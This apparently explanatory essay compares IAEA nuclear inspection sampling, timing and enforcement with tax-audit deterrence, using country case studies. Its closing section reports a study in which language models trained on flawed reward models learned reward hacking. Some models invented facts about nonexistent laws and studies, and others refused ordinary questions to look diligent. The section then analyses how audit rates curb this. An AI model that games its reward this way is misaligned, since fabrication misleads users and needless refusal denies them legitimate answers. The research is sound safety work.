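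A plant that handles 100 kg a year has an expected error of 1 kg, so a theft of 8 kg would almost certainly set off the alarm. At the same false alarm rate, the yearly balance has at least a 90% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity only at plants that handle up to about 220 kg a year.

More frequent material balances make abrupt diversion easier to detect. If the large plant could calculate its balance every month with the same 1% error, the monthly error would be about 6.7 kg, and a theft of 8 kg in one month would have a 13% chance of setting off that month's alarm. But if a state spread the theft over twelve months, the chance of at least one alarm during the year would rise only from 11% with no theft to about 15%. Real plants would do worse, since they also have to estimate the material inside running equipment, and some errors repeat every month instead of averaging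 out.

The IAEA therefore supplements the balance by tracking the unexplained difference over several years, comparing its own measurements with the operator's, and using seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between inspections.

### How many containers to measure

An operator can hide a theft either in the measurement error, which doesn't require falsifying the records, or by falsifying them. Suppose a store contains 200 containers that each hold 2 kg of plutonium, and the operator empties four of them but still lists them as full. The books balance, so inspectors can find the theft only by measuring one of the four.

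Let N be the number of containers, r the number the operator has to falsify to obtain a significant quantity, and b the chance of missing the theft that the IAEA is willing to accept. If inspectors measure n containers at random, they miss any particular one with probability 1 − n/N, and they miss all r with a probability of about (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself r times. Setting this equal to b gives the IAEA's formula:

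n = N(1 − b^(1/r)), rounded up.

In this store, r is 8/2, or 4. For a detection probability of 90%, b is 0.1 and inspectors have to measure 88 containers. The other two levels the IAEA commonly uses are 50%, which requires measuring 32 containers, and 20%, which requires measuring 11. If a single container held enough for a weapon, r would be 1 and inspectors would have to measure 180 of the 200 to reach 90%.

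The number of containers inspectors need to measure grows in proportion to the store, because a thief needs only four containers however large the store is. With 400 containers of 2 kg each, inspectors need to measure 176. In an opinion poll, by contrast, the necessary sample hardly depends on the country's population.

The operator could also take a little from many containers, which makes a falsified container easier to pick but harder to recognise.

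| Taken from each container | Containers falsified | Measurements for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| All 2 kg | 4 | 88 |
| 1 kg | 8 | 51 |
| 0.2 kg | 40 | 12 |

A quick radiation check may be enough to notice that a container is empty, while finding that a tenth of the material is missing may require a laboratory analysis. Inspectors can cover both cases, as well as the case where half is missing, by measuring 12 containers very precisely, another 39 well enough to notice that half is missing, and another 37 quickly.

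These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a falsified container when they measure it. If they recognise it only 80% of the time, measuring 88 containers gives a detection probability of about 82% instead of 90%. The IAEA multiplies the chance that inspectors measure a given falsified container by the chance that they then recognise it, just as one would multiply the audit rate by the thoroughness of the audit in tax enforcement.

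A 90% chance of detection is enough to deter a risk-neutral state if the penalty for being caught, F, is more than one-ninth of the gain from cheating undetected, g, while a 20% chance is enough only if F is more than four times g. Choosing between these levels therefore also involves a guess about the state's motives, even if the IAEA does not describe it that way.

### Surprise visits

The operator has to give inspectors a list of everything in the store before they choose what to measure. With surprise visits, the operator also doesn't know in advance when inspectors will come. INFCIRC/153 normally requires at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. But paragraph 84 allows some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

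Fuel fabrication plants turn uranium into reactor fuel and ship it out all year, so an inspector who comes on fixed dates never sees most of it. Two plants can also hide a theft by lending each other material just before an inspection. The IAEA used to prevent this by inspecting several plants at the same time, which requires many inspectors. In many cases it now uses short-notice random inspections instead.

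These inspections rely on an electronic "mailbox". The operator enters each delivery, batch and shipment soon after it happens, and nobody can change the entries later. The operator also keeps the material at the plant for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive on a random date and compare what they find with the entries. The operator doesn't know which entries they will be able to check, so every entry has to be correct. The glossary describes this as 100% coverage of domestic transfers, meaning that inspectors could check any transfer, not that they check all of them.

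Centrifuges at enrichment plants spin uranium gas to separate out the uranium-235. An operator who has declared an enrichment level of 5% could rearrange them to produce material for a weapon. Inspectors would notice this most easily inside the centrifuge halls, but the design of the machines is secret, partly because it would help other countries build their own. The simplest way to protect the design was to keep inspectors outside and let them check only what went in and came out. In 1983, six countries and the inspectorates agreed on a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors enter the halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year.

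Surprise visits work better when evidence lasts longer. Suppose inspectors enter the halls of an enrichment plant on six random days a year, and an operator needs ten days to make some highly enriched uranium and put everything back. The chance that at least one visit falls within those ten days is about 15%. But inspectors also wipe surfaces to collect uranium particles. If these remain detectable for 60 days, the chance of detection rises to about two-thirds without any more visits.

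At reactors, the three-month goal for spent fuel led to interim inspections every quarter. In countries where the IAEA has found no sign of secret nuclear activities, it has replaced many of these with random interim inspections. For example, in a country with 20 reactors, inspectors might make one surprise visit a year to each of four randomly chosen reactors, instead of three interim visits to each of the 20. That would reduce the number of interim visits from 60 to four, and every operator would still face a one-in-five chance of a surprise visit each year.

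Inspectors might not notice a missing fuel assembly until the yearly inventory. The IAEA accepts this risk because spent fuel is useless for a weapon without a reprocessing plant, and it has found no sign of a secret one in these countries.

### Looking for what a state has not declared

In the sampling formula, N counts only the containers on the list. If a state built a secret enrichment plant and fed it undeclared uranium, inspectors could measure every container in every declared store and find nothing wrong. Until the early 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on declared sites, although its agreements covered all nuclear material in peaceful use. It changed its approach after some states turned out to have undeclared material and plants.

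In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to the standard agreement. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. These visits, called complementary access, let inspectors check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. The protocol also entitles inspectors to multiple-entry visas, which makes it harder for a state to predict a visit from a visa application.

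The Additional Protocol does not allow the IAEA to check these declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors can visit some places selectively to make sure there is no undeclared material. For others, they need a specific question or inconsistency to resolve, which makes complementary access closer to a targeted tax audit than a random one. By mid-2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

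With this broader information, the IAEA began to plan inspections for each state as a whole. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat this "State-level concept" as the latest main stage in the development of safeguards. Under the older Safeguards Criteria, inspectors did the same checks at every plant of a given type, because the IAEA assumed that any state might have a hidden way to turn material into a weapon. Roberts points out in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the IAEA could not afford to meet its timeliness goals everywhere, and that many of the plants involved posed very little risk.

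Planners now start by listing the routes by which a state could technically obtain material for a weapon. For example, a state might remove spent fuel from a reactor, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant, and make plutonium metal at a hidden site. Planners then estimate how long each route would take, from "near term" (two years or less) to "long term" (five years or more). They set higher detection goals for routes that are faster or involve more sensitive material. Finally, they set a target for each step and choose inspections to meet it.

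The IAEA needs to detect only one of the steps, so checking for all of them raises its chance of catching the state. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing the missing fuel, a 20% chance of noticing the reprocessing and a 10% chance of finding the hidden site. If these chances are independent, the state avoids detection at all three steps 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of the time, so the IAEA has a 64% chance of detecting at least one.

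This analysis considers what a state could do, not what it wants to do, so the IAEA can treat countries differently without accusing any of them. Roberts still expects such standards to be hard to apply fairly to very different countries. By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the latest version of the method for 45 states. In almost all of them, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell.

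### What inspection games can add

The IAEA's sampling formula determines how many containers inspectors measure, but not when they visit. Rudolf Avenhaus and Thomas Krieger have studied the timing problem for years. In one family of models, the state tries to maximize the time between the start of a diversion and its discovery, and the inspector tries to minimize it.

Suppose inspectors take a full inventory at the end of each year and can make one visit in between. If they always come at midyear, a state that starts diverting nuclear material just after an inspection has six months before the next one. Choosing the date at random, with every day of the year equally likely, doesn't help, because a state that starts on 1 January still has six months on average.

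*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) extends a model by Diamond that gives a better plan. The inspector visits only in the first 63% of the year, or about 7.6 months, and later dates are more likely than earlier ones. If t is the share of the year that has passed, the chance that the visit has happened is −ln(1 − t). The visit comes 4.4 months into the year on average, so a state that starts cheating on 1 January has that long before the inspector arrives. A state that waits until 7.6 months have passed also has 4.4 months, until the year-end inventory. Any starting date in between gives the same average.

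However, this works only if the state cannot see the visit. If it can, it will wait until the inspector leaves and then start, which gives it 7.6 months on average. No other inspection schedule would guarantee an average below six months either. A state that starts on 1 January has until the visit, and one that waits for the visit has the rest of the year. The two periods add up to twelve months, so at least one of them averages six months or more. Cameras that send images to the IAEA have an advantage here, since the operator can't tell when somebody looks at the images.

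In other models, a discovery counts only if it comes within a critical time. Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, compare a fixed number of inspections with a plan that fixes only the expected number. They find that the fixed number has no deterrent effect, because a state that can count inspections knows when none are left.

The remedy is again to drop the quota and decide at random in each period whether to inspect. With a one-in-four chance of an inspection each month, the IAEA inspects three times a year on average. If each inspection detects any diversion made that month but none made earlier, this deters a risk-neutral state whose loss F is more than three times its gain g. Krieger and Avenhaus note that such a plan might cost more than a fixed number of inspections. The random draws would require six or more inspections in about one year in 18.

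Krieger and Avenhaus call safeguards effective if the state's best choice is to comply, and efficient if they achieve this at the lowest cost. To know whether safeguards are effective, the IAEA would need "political parameters", meaning the state's g and F, as well as technical ones such as p. But if a model assumes that diversion occurs and is used only to work out how to detect it quickly, the best plan usually depends on technical parameters alone. Such a model is easier for the IAEA to use because the agency doesn't have to estimate what a nuclear weapon is worth to a member state.

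It is unclear how much the IAEA uses such models. Germany paid for this research as part of its support programme for safeguards, and Avenhaus and Krieger say some of the models are ready for immediate use while others are mainly theoretical. The IAEA calls better randomisation schemes key to effective and efficient inspections, but does not explain in the same passage how it designs them.

### Inspectors, limits and money

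In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. That is an average of a little over two per location, although inspectors spend far more time at some plants than at others. In 2023 they spent over 14,000 days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

INFCIRC/153 also limits how much the IAEA can inspect. A site with less than 5 kg of plutonium, or an equivalent amount of other material, gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger plutonium plants, the yearly limit in person-days is 30 times the square root of the amount of plutonium in kilograms, but never below 450. The large reprocessing plant in the earlier example could have up to about 2,680 person-days of inspection a year. The limit for a plant with 225 kg is 450, so the large plant can have only six times as much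 inspection for about 36 times as much plutonium.

The IAEA spent around €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards in the early 2020s, and some countries make additional voluntary contributions. The IAEA says in a brochure that funding has not kept up with demand.

States and the public can see less of what the IAEA achieves with this money than they used to. In its yearly safeguards report in 2000, the IAEA stated how far inspectors had met their quantity and timeliness goals, but later reports contained less of this information, according to the American think tank FDD (2017). Publishing these figures would make it easier to check whether the IAEA keeps to its plans, though too much detail could help a state predict inspections.

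The IAEA also depends on states to let its inspectors in. Thirteen states with little or no declared nuclear material still have an old form of agreement that suspends the IAEA's right to inspect, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about whether they comply. War can also stop inspections, as in Iran, where the IAEA halted all field verification in February 2026 and by early June had carried out only one routine inspection since, at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026).

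## Has the risk of detection kept states from diverting nuclear material?

No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the American think tank CSIS. It is hard to tell how much fear of the inspectors contributed to this record, because most of the treaty's members probably never wanted a bomb, and a government that considers diverting plutonium and decides against it has no reason to tell anyone.

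There are also very few cases to study. Smetana and O'Mahoney (2022) cite a count of 31 states with the ability to build nuclear weapons. Ten built them, four after the treaty was signed. Of those four, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, South Africa joined only after dismantling its weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first nuclear test. Nobody can randomly assign inspections to countries the way Minnesota randomly assigned letters to taxpayers.

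Individual cases are still useful, because they show which of the model's assumptions held and which did not.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq accepted IAEA inspections in the 1970s and declared its research reactors and their fuel. Inspectors came to the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. During the 1980s, Iraq also built a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The IAEA learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to let inspectors go almost anywhere.

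Sampling declared material could not have found Iraq's secret enrichment plants, so p, the probability of detection, was zero for them. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) cites Iraq as the example of the harm done when detection breaks down, because the failure undermined international confidence in inspections. The failure was also one of the reasons for the Additional Protocol.

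Yet Iraq also provides some evidence that inspections deter. It had highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel from France and the Soviet Union, but for years it left this fuel alone and spent enormous sums on enriching uranium itself. It may have feared that inspectors would notice missing fuel. It may also have wanted a steady supply, since the fuel was enough for only about one bomb. If fear of inspectors was the reason, inspections pushed the weapons programme onto a slower and more expensive route, though they did not stop it.

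After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq changed its mind and started a crash programme to extract the uranium from the inspected fuel and build a single weapon within months. Inspectors found nothing missing in November, and air strikes in January 1991 stopped the work before Iraq had extracted the uranium. When the programme began, Iraq was already under a trade embargo and expected a war. Being caught could not make its position much worse, so the loss F was small and the inspections had little power to deter.

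### North Korea in 1992 and 1993

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union required it to do so before supplying power reactors. It should have concluded an inspection agreement within about 18 months of starting negotiations, but it did not sign one until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams.

Inspectors visited six times between May 1992 and February 1993 and took wipe samples from inside the equipment in which North Korea had handled plutonium. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes americium, which then builds up again at a known rate as one form of plutonium decays, so the ratio between the two shows when the separation took place. According to Peh and Park, the samples pointed to three rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. They cite IAEA officials' estimate of 7 to 14 kg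 of plutonium, roughly one or two significant quantities and about 100 times the declared amount.

The IAEA then asked to see two waste sites that American satellites had spotted. North Korea refused and also rejected a formal demand for a special inspection. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. In April the IAEA's Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance and referred it to the UN Security Council.

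The measurements therefore worked, but only after North Korea had separated the plutonium, which it did before its agreement took effect. Its false declaration exposed it. A government that expected to be caught would probably have made a more plausible declaration, so North Korea may have thought detection much less likely than it was.

The penalty was a bigger problem. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply, but its members could not agree on sanctions because China might have vetoed them. The United States opened talks, and in 1994 it promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production. Peh and Park quote a historian who thinks that the North Korean leadership wanted to get as much as possible in exchange for complying. If the leadership was right to expect a reward, being caught was no worse than complying, so F was zero or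 negative, and no probability of detection can deter a state in that position.

Peh and Park argue that critics are wrong to call this a failure of the treaty. The IAEA has no power to punish anyone, and in their view it did its job by producing evidence others could act on. The Security Council based its resolution on the Board's finding, and the freeze that followed held back North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. Their argument is a good defence of detection, but it gives less support to deterrence, since North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

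### South Korea's experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000 without declaring it. It also acknowledged that scientists had separated plutonium in the early 1980s. The amounts were about 200 milligrams of uranium and less than a gram of plutonium, each under one ten-thousandth of a significant quantity.

South Korea's Additional Protocol, which required it to declare more, had come into force that February. In the late 1990s, inspectors had also found traces of plutonium in samples from a former reactor site. The government may have confessed because it expected the IAEA to find out anyway. If so, the new rules exposed old violations by making detection seem more likely, before inspectors had made much use of the rules.

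The government said that it had not known about the laser experiments. If that is true, the people who broke the rules did not stand to suffer from an international penalty. A threat against a state can deter its scientists only if the state watches them and can punish them.

The Board expressed serious concern that South Korea had not reported the work, but it did not make a formal finding of non-compliance or refer the case to the Security Council. One can defend this mild response as proportionate, since it preserves marginal deterrence and gives other states a reason to confess. Critics saw it as favouritism towards an American ally. Both explanations fit the facts, and one case is not enough to tell which is right.

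### Iran from 2002 to the strikes

An Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and its heavy water site at Arak in August 2002, and the IAEA then confirmed both. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in 2006. The first UN sanctions followed that December, more than four years after the disclosure. Peh and Park blame the delay on Iranian obstruction and international politics.

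The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. It also gave inspectors much more access, including to workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran kept to the main limits until 2019, a year after the United States had left the agreement and brought back its own sanctions. Iran then broke the limits openly, so inspectors had little to detect. This suggests that sanctions relief had been an important reason to comply, since a high probability of detection was not enough once the relief was gone.

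Iran reduced the IAEA's access in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA (2025) says that as a result it lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's centrifuges and some of its materials, meaning an unbroken record of what existed and where. The agency does not expect to be able to restore that record.

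Inspectors could still measure the enriched uranium. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade. The IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of it, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The whole stock contained about ten significant quantities. Iran may have left it in declared stores because it feared being caught, but it also had little need to divert anything, because it could build up almost everything it needed for a weapon in front of the inspectors and put off deciding whether to build one.

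On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had not explained nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. That day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

### What inspectors know about Iran now

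The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the attacks began, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable". The United States and Israel attacked Iran again later that month.

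As of November 2026, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. The IAEA does not know where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

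The IAEA also cannot say how much of Iran's highly enriched uranium survived. It believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In early 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The IAEA has not measured this material for about 17 months, compared with its traditional goal of one month. In its latest report, it says it cannot conclude that there has been no diversion, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

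Without access, the IAEA can only report that it does not know whether Iran has diverted material, which is different from finding that it has. By contrast, a tax authority that cannot get into a shop can usually estimate the owner's income and send a bill, leaving the owner to prove the estimate wrong. Iran cannot refuse access secretly, but the refusal hides whatever happens afterwards. The standard model assumes that the inspector sets p, or at least the audit rate, but here the inspected state can lower p almost to zero if it is willing to accept the consequences of a refusal.

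### Does joining the treaty reduce weapons programmes?

Researchers can compare many countries over many years to look for a statistical effect of the treaty. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's summary of 13 such studies. Six found that members were less likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

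The effect of inspections is hard to measure, mainly because countries choose whether to join the treaty. Some join because they don't want nuclear weapons anyway, so inspections change nothing for them. Others want weapons but join under pressure, and the treaty then stops them from getting any. A third group joins under one leader and regrets it under the next. The treaty affects only the second and third groups, but all three look the same in the data, because a government that wants a bomb will deny it.

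In a 2016 study, Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each country was to join the treaty, then comparing members with similar countries that had stayed out. They estimated that a country's chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14% if it was a member and 6.65% if it was not. A hidden difference between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse this result. But a wish for nuclear weapons, which governments take great care to hide, could be such a difference.

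Some states with nuclear weapons programmes join the treaty and cheat, while others stay outside it. *Disaggregating Noncompliance* (Fuhrmann and Berejikian, 2012) studied all countries with active programmes between 1968 and 2004. Those whose leaders faced stronger domestic constraints were less likely to cheat inside the treaty and more likely to stay outside it. This selection can bias comparisons of members and non-members in either direction. Democracies that want a bomb raise the share of non-members seeking weapons, which makes the treaty look more effective, while autocrats who join in bad faith raise the share among members and make it look less effective.

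Even a perfect estimate would not isolate the fear of detection, because members also get help with civilian nuclear technology, make a public promise that may be embarrassing to break, and learn that their neighbours are under inspection too. A country that feels safer because its rival is being inspected has less reason to want a bomb, so the country's gain g in the model is lower. This could be a large benefit of inspections, but it is separate from the deterrent effect of the country's own risk of being caught.

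### Allies, sanctions and spies

Sceptics credit other causes, such as protection by a nuclear-armed ally, which also reduces g. South Korea had a weapons programme in the 1970s because it doubted American protection. It gave up the programme after the United States threatened to withdraw support, not because of pressure from the IAEA. A 2014 study of many countries by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found less proliferation among those with security guarantees. But countries do not receive guarantees at random. A country that has already decided against nuclear weapons may look for an ally instead, which would make guarantees seem more effective than they are. Guarantees also go to countries in danger, which are the most tempted to build a bomb, and that would make guarantees seem less effective.

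In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that sanctions work mainly as a threat. After the United States passed laws in the 1970s to cut off aid to countries that sought weapons technology, countries that depended on the United States mostly stopped starting weapons programmes. The countries that went ahead and suffered sanctions were the ones with the least to lose. Anyone who studies only sanctions that were carried out will therefore find mostly failures and miss the countries that the threat deterred.

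*The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) compared policies towards nuclear programmes from 1945 to 2012 and found that lasting offers of cooperation were the most effective at getting states to cut back, while coercion was the most likely to backfire. This is consistent with Miller, because earlier threats failed to deter any state that already has a programme. Governments may also save coercion for the most stubborn cases, which would make it look less effective than it is.

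Part of the probability of detection comes from intelligence services. American satellites found the North Korean waste sites, and outsiders revealed Natanz. Peh and Park list Syria as a case that the IAEA detected by its own means, because inspectors found uranium particles at an undeclared site in 2008. But Israel had bombed the building there the year before, so the inspectors already knew where to look. Intelligence and inspections support each other. Satellites can show inspectors where to go, and other governments find it much harder to dismiss a swab from inside a building than a claim by a rival's spies.

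Governments do not always reveal the violations they detect. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) presents a theory of why. Other states learn from publicity that cheating is common and that a neighbour may be dangerous, and both can tempt them to cheat. A government that doubts it can reverse a violation may therefore keep quiet. If so, the public list of cases leaves out some detected violations, and detection by a foreign intelligence service does not always lead to a penalty.

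### A penalty that nobody can look up

Unlike an American considering tax fraud, a state considering diverting plutonium cannot look up the penalty in the law. The IAEA's Board has to vote on whether there is non-compliance and report it to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. Individual states can also act on their own, with anything from a protest to an air strike. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), another American think tank, called enforcement the main weakness of the system because it is so hard to get the Security Council to agree.

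The latest Iranian case shows how slow the formal route can be. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance, but it put this off three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It voted to report Iran only on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after finding it non-compliant, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto sanctions in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Farrey's *Syria* (2026) notes that questions from the time of the Assad government stayed open for fifteen years. Progress came only under a new government.

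The 2015 agreement with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. Any one participant could bring back the old UN sanctions unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, so vetoing that resolution would restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. The procedure is a way to commit to a penalty, but Russia and China reject the result, and sanctions are weaker when large countries ignore them.

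Kaplow (2015) argues that states decide which violators to punish by considering how likely a penalty is to change the violator's behaviour and how much harm would follow from letting the violation continue. They judge this partly by which other non-proliferation agreements the violator has joined. On this account, a state's expected penalty depends on its general reputation as well as on what it did, and South Korea could expect leniency because it had accepted so many of the rules.

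The effect on the deterrence threshold depends on what happens when a violation is detected but not punished. Let k be the chance that detection leads to a penalty. If an unpunished state carries on and keeps its gain, it complies only when

p > g/(k(g + F)).

If detection ends the project, the state loses its gain even if it is not penalized, and the threshold is g/(g + kF). The table shows both thresholds for a penalty nine times the gain.

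| Chance of a penalty after detection | Threshold if the state keeps its gain | Threshold if detection ends the project |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 18% |
| 25% | 40% | 31% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% |
| 5% | No probability is enough | 69% |

If the state can keep its gain, an inspection plan with a 90% detection probability deters it as long as the state thinks the chance of a penalty after detection (k) is above about 11%. A plan with a 20% detection probability works only if the state thinks k is above 50%. The IAEA can improve its inspections, but it has little control over k, and a state with a veto-holding ally may think k is close to zero.

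Uncertainty about the size of the penalty is less of a problem. If the average penalty stays the same, uncertainty makes no difference to a risk-neutral government and deters a risk-averse one more strongly. But leaders who think they are about to lose power anyway may prefer to gamble. The penalty can also fall over time, because a state that has finished a bomb is much more dangerous to attack. A tax evader gets no such protection by evading more, which is one reason early detection matters much more for plutonium than for tax.

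Air strikes raise the possible penalty for cheating, but they can also reduce the benefit of complying. Suppose a state would gain 10 from a secret programme and lose 90 if caught, so a detection chance above 10% would deter it. Now suppose it believes that its declared plants will be bombed even if it complies, a loss of 50, and that hidden plants will escape unless found. Compared with complying, cheating now leaves the state 60 better off if it succeeds and only 40 worse off if it is caught, so the threshold rises to 60%. Iran's case is a poor guide to how many states think this way, because it had an unusually large stock of highly enriched uranium and unanswered questions about its past. A country with a few power reactors and no enrichment plant has little reason to expect the same treatment.

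## What does an audit rate do to an AI model during training?

An audit rate can affect an AI model in training even if nothing in the model keeps track of it, whereas a taxpayer has to form some idea of the chance of an audit before it can affect what he declares. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. If audits lower the rewards for violations often enough, the model will commit fewer of them.

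Training can also create the violations. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models with two reward models, which are programs that score answers in place of human judges. Neither reward model could check facts, and nobody told the language models which answers would score well. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and the two language models trained with it invented details about nonexistent laws, studies and companies in 97% and 100% of tests. The other favored answers that looked diligent. The language models trained with it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually by explaining how to look up the answer. Before training, those figures were 10% and 21%.

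### A threshold without beliefs

Suppose a model violates a rule with probability v. A violation earns g more than a compliant output if no audit finds it and F less if one does. In the simplest case, where a single adjustable number controls v, the average push that training gives to that number is proportional to

v(1 − v) × [(1 − p)g − pF].

The part in square brackets is the average result of violating, so the deterrence threshold applies to training too. This holds even though the model does not compare gain with loss, because the training program adds up the rewards.

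Becker's case for rare checks with heavy penalties looks unusually strong in AI training. The penalty is a number in the training program, so the model cannot run out of money to pay it and no jury will refuse to impose it. Training that maximises average reward is also risk-neutral.

Training compares outputs that the model has produced, so it changes the model little when nearly all of them are violations or nearly all are compliant. Because of the factor v(1 − v), the push against violations is about 25 times weaker if the model violates 1% of the time than if it violates half the time. Training cannot penalise a violation that never appears. Human deterrence does not have this limitation, because a person can be afraid to try something he has never done.

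### One training run is a small sample

The formula describes an average over many possible samples, but each update uses only one. For an output that always violates, a 2% audit rate with a fine of 50 and a 20% rate with a fine of 5 both give an average fine of 1, but the variance is 49 at the low rate and 4 at the high one.

Training programs often generate several answers to the same question and compare them. In a group of eight, the chance that no answer is audited is about 85% at the 2% rate and 17% at the 20% rate. If four of the eight answers contain violations, the chance that none of those four is audited is 92% at the low rate and 41% at the high one. Whenever that happens, the violating answers score higher than the compliant ones, and the update makes violations more likely. At the low rate, a few very large corrections have to reverse many small updates that favor violations.

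A common way to compare the answers is to subtract the average reward of the other seven from each one's reward. Suppose all eight answers violate equally and an audit deducts 50 from the reward of one. That answer ends up with −50 and each of the others with about +7, so the update favours the seven unaudited answers even though the audited one was no worse. The effects on violating in general cancel out, and the model learns only to avoid the wording of the audited answer.

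Some methods, including the original form of the widely used GRPO, also divide the result by the spread of rewards within the group. In the same example, the fined answer then gets about −2.6 whether the fine was 50 or 5, because a larger fine increases the spread in proportion. With such a method, heavier fines can barely make up for rarer audits.

A low audit rate can also miss rare violations entirely. Suppose a run uses 307,200 outputs and one in 10,000 contains a certain violation, so that it appears about 31 times. The chance that none of these outputs is audited is 54% at a 2% audit rate, compared with 0.1% at a 20% rate. Each time the violation goes unaudited, training makes it slightly more common. It may become common enough for an audit to catch it later, but only if the run is long enough. Becker could rely on averages over thousands of offenders, but a developer may train a model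 only once.

### An experiment with three audit rates

Wang and colleagues tested whether these differences matter in practice. They used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and trained it against a reward model of the same family. They defined the true quality of an answer as the average score from two larger reward models. The part of an answer's reward that true quality does not justify is its rent:

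rent = reward model's score − true score.

Without audits, 41% of the rise in the model's score during training was rent.

They based their audit rule on Allingham and Sandmo's model of tax evasion. The training program audits each output with a fixed probability. An output without an audit keeps the reward model's score. An audited output instead receives

true score − fine × (rent above a tolerance).

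The tolerance exempts small amounts of rent, and 90% of the untrained model's answers fell within it. In tax terms, an audit always finds everything, takes back the undeserved reward and adds a penalty.

Wang and colleagues chose three combinations of audit rate and fine, each with an average fine (the audit rate times the fine) of 1. They picked this level after short trial runs in which it closed 44% of the gap in rent between training without audits and training on the true score. Average fines of 0.1 and 0.3 closed 17% and 20%.

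Each run had 600 updates, and in each update the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 questions. Two other AI models then compared answers from the trained model with answers from the starting model on 300 questions. The win rate is how often they preferred the trained model. Wang and colleagues used the win rate as their main measure because the audits had already trained the model on the true score.

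| Condition | Audit rate | Fine | Win rate | Rent as a share of the score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| Audits without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Rare audits, heavy fine | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Medium | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Frequent audits, light fine | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| True score for every output | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | None |

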